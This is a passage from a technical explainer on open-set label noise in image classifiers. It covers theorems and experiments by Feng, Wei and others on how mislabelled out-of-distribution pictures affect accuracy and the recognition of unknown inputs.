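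Their first theorem compares two pictures that are equally likely to have a wrong label, one of them more prone to open-set noise. If both pictures are equally common and each almost certainly belongs to a single class, the one more prone to open-set noise adds less error in both kinds of network.

This is because a network that learns to call a husky a wolf misclassifies an animal whose correct class is on the list. No listed class is correct for the coyote, so a wrong label on it does less harm to accuracy.

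The theorem's assumptions limit its result. A picture that is almost certainly a coyote always has a wrong label, so a fair comparison under the theorem requires a husky that people nearly always mislabel. The theorem is also about changing only one picture at a time. It does not cover how memorising a coyote affects the network's predictions for real wolves, which would cause most of the damage to test accuracy.

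Feng and colleagues therefore tested the claim on CIFAR100-O and a similar ImageNet dataset. They used a network trained from scratch to approximate the overfitted case, and a one-layer classifier on a frozen pretrained network to approximate the fitted case. In both cases, open-set noise lowered accuracy much less than closed-set noise.

A second theorem compares easy and hard open-set noise in the same setting. In a fitted network, easy noise adds no more error than hard noise, but in an overfitted network the order reverses.

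Suppose the listed classes are wolf and dog, and the hard mode labels coyotes "wolf". One picture has a probability of 0.7 of being a coyote, 0.2 of being a wolf and 0.1 of being a dog. For a second picture, the wolf and dog probabilities are swapped. If only the listed classes count, the best classifier is wrong one time in three on either picture.

| Picture | Noise | Labelled "wolf" | Error, fitted network | Error, overfitted network |
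|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards wolf | easy | 55% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Leans towards wolf | hard | 90% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Leans towards dog | easy | 45% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Leans towards dog | hard | 80% | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Easy noise adds the same amount to the probability of every listed class, so it never changes which one is largest, and a fitted network loses no accuracy. Hard noise can make the wrong class the most probable, as it does for the second picture. An overfitted network repeats the label it memorised, so it does better when most labels match the likelier class. Hard noise is worse for both networks on the second picture, so the overfitted half of the theorem depends on coyotes usually leaning towards "wolf", and with these numbers more than half of them would have to.

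The accuracy of ordinary training on CIFAR100-O matches the overfitted half. As the share of out-of-distribution examples rose from 10% to 40%, accuracy fell by 13 points with easy noise and by 4 points with hard noise.

### Adding OOD pictures on purpose

If OOD pictures do little harm, they might even be useful. Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* by adding unrelated pictures to CIFAR-10.

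The experiment added up to 300,000 random photographs to CIFAR-10 training, excluding any that showed a CIFAR-10 class. Each photograph had a fixed random label. Every training step used one batch from CIFAR-10 and one from the added photographs. A comparison experiment instead added photographs that did belong to the CIFAR-10 classes but had random labels.

When CIFAR-10's labels were clean, adding a small number of OOD pictures lowered accuracy, but larger numbers did less harm. When 40% of the labels were wrong, adding enough OOD pictures raised accuracy above that of ordinary training. The extra pictures from the CIFAR-10 classes lowered accuracy in both cases.

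Wei and colleagues explain this by the network's limited capacity. Memorising random labels on the extra pictures takes up capacity and time, so the network memorises the wrong labels in CIFAR-10 more slowly. They also found, consistent with this, that the wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 examples had a higher loss around epoch 140 when there were more extra pictures.

A network can eventually memorise any fixed set of labels, so their final method draws a new random label for each extra picture in every epoch. The network then has nothing stable to memorise. The total loss is

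total loss = loss on the training set + η × loss on the extra pictures,

where η sets the weight of the extra pictures. With ten classes, the best the network can do on an extra picture is to give every class a probability of 0.1.

The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last five epochs. In the OOD columns, CIFAR-100 pictures replaced 40% of the training set before the method added its own extra pictures.

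| Method | 50% symmetric noise | With extra pictures | 40% OOD | With extra pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.5% | 82.5% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| Decoupling | 80.8% | 81.5% | 84.7% | 86.2% |
| Co-teaching | 86.7% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 91.9% |
| JoCoR | 88.4% | 91.2% | 88.8% | 91.7% |

The extra pictures helped in every case. Even when 40% of the training set was already OOD, adding more OOD pictures raised the accuracy of ordinary training by three points. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, where the extra pictures came from ImageNet's non-clothing classes. Ordinary training's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.5% at its best epoch, and DivideMix's rose from 74.3% to 74.9%.

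In the same table, selecting examples by small loss helps little against easy open-set noise. Co-teaching beat ordinary training by 17 points under symmetric noise but by only 1.5 points with 40% OOD pictures, where JoCoR matched ordinary training and Decoupling did worse. The OOD pictures left less room for improvement, since ordinary training reached 88.5% accuracy with 40% OOD pictures and only 86.9% with 20% symmetric noise.

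Despite these results, the OOD pictures in a web collection could still be harmful. Wei and colleagues knew which pictures were OOD, kept them apart from the training set and could change their labels. In a web collection, OOD pictures are mixed in with the rest, and each has one fixed label that often suits its appearance. Wei and colleagues point out that OOD pictures resembling their labelled class might have a different effect. They also found that the benefit shrank when they blended the extra pictures with pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes.

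*Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space* compared training with and without open-set noise (OOD images) on the version of CIFAR-100 with 80 known classes. At 80% symmetric noise, where few labels were correct to begin with, adding open-set noise lowered performance considerably.

*Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) found the milder effect of open-set noise in a different task, predicting a number instead of a class. The number is a person's age, predicted from face photographs in the IMDB-Clean set. The method divides the range of ages into fragments and trains each classifier on a pair of them. For a classifier trained on fragments 1 and 3, a face from fragment 1 labelled as fragment 3 is closed-set noise, and a face from fragment 2 labelled as fragment 3 is open-set noise.

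The researchers started with a fixed set of clean examples and added increasing amounts of either closed-set or open-set noise. Closed-set noise raised the prediction error considerably more. Their method takes advantage of this by splitting the task into pairs, which turns many errors that would be closed-set noise for a single classifier into open-set noise for the smaller ones.

### Good accuracy and poor recognition of unknown pictures

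All these accuracy figures come from test pictures of the listed classes. Feng and colleagues also measured whether the trained network could tell pictures of listed classes from those of other classes, using its highest confidence as the score. The table shows the results for ordinary training on CIFAR100-O.

| OOD share of training set | Accuracy, easy | AUC, easy | Accuracy, hard | AUC, hard |
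|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.6% | 0.804 | 87.2% | 0.770 |
| 20% | 80.4% | 0.793 | 84.7% | 0.728 |
| 30% | 77.0% | 0.773 | 84.2% | 0.692 |
| 40% | 71.4% | 0.754 | 82.9% | 0.664 |

Hard noise barely affected accuracy but seriously impaired the recognition of unknown pictures. As hard noise rose from 10% to 40%, accuracy fell by 4 points, while the AUC fell from 0.770 to 0.664, losing about 40% of its margin over chance. Easy noise instead caused a large drop in accuracy and a smaller one in AUC.

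A network that trains on coyotes labelled "wolf" can still tell wolves from dogs, but it also becomes confident that a coyote is a wolf, so its top confidence doesn't show that the coyote is out-of-distribution.

Feng and colleagues also tried two loss functions designed to tolerate wrong labels, and neither helped. At 40% hard noise, the two losses gave AUCs of 0.639 and 0.651, slightly below that of ordinary cross-entropy.

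When Feng and colleagues fitted a one-layer classifier on frozen features, the AUC rose as they added easy noise. This is probably because such a classifier cannot memorise the random labels, so it learns to spread its probability evenly over the listed classes when a picture looks like the OOD ones. The changing labels used by Wei and colleagues have the same effect on a network trained from scratch.

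Wei and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric label noise and tested how well top confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones. Averaged over ten sets of unfamiliar images, three of which were artificial noise, the AUC was 0.55 with ordinary training and 0.97 with the extra images. At a cutoff that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network also accepted 92% of the unfamiliar images, while the network trained with extra images accepted 13%.

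Outlier Exposure, an earlier method used for comparison, trains the network directly towards an even prediction on the extra pictures. It reached an AUC of 0.94, but its accuracy was 78.1%, about the same as the 77.9% from ordinary training. The changing labels raised accuracy to 86.3%. Training towards an even prediction makes the network's predictions less certain on unfamiliar pictures, but it does not keep the network from memorising wrong labels elsewhere.

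Both methods need images that are known to be OOD. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Unleashing the potential of open-set noisy samples against label noise* that OOD examples are especially hard to identify in medical images, because the classes look so alike, and that existing methods often discard these examples.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GAMR*, generate artificial outliers during training, so they need no real OOD pictures. Their method first collects examples that a DivideMix-style split has classified as clean for several epochs in a row. It finds the minimum and maximum of each network feature among these examples, draws random points between those limits, and keeps the points that lie far from the centre of every class. An extra loss term trains the network to separate these points from the clean examples, which also pulls each class into a tighter group.

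Removing the invented outliers lowered accuracy on CIFAR by 1.1 to 1.9 points. On new pictures from five other datasets, the full method averaged an AUC of 0.92 over four noise settings, compared with 0.89 for each of two other methods. Peng and colleagues used only flipped labels in these training sets, so the gain may not carry over to a set that already contains coyotes labelled "wolf", which the method could mistake for clean examples.
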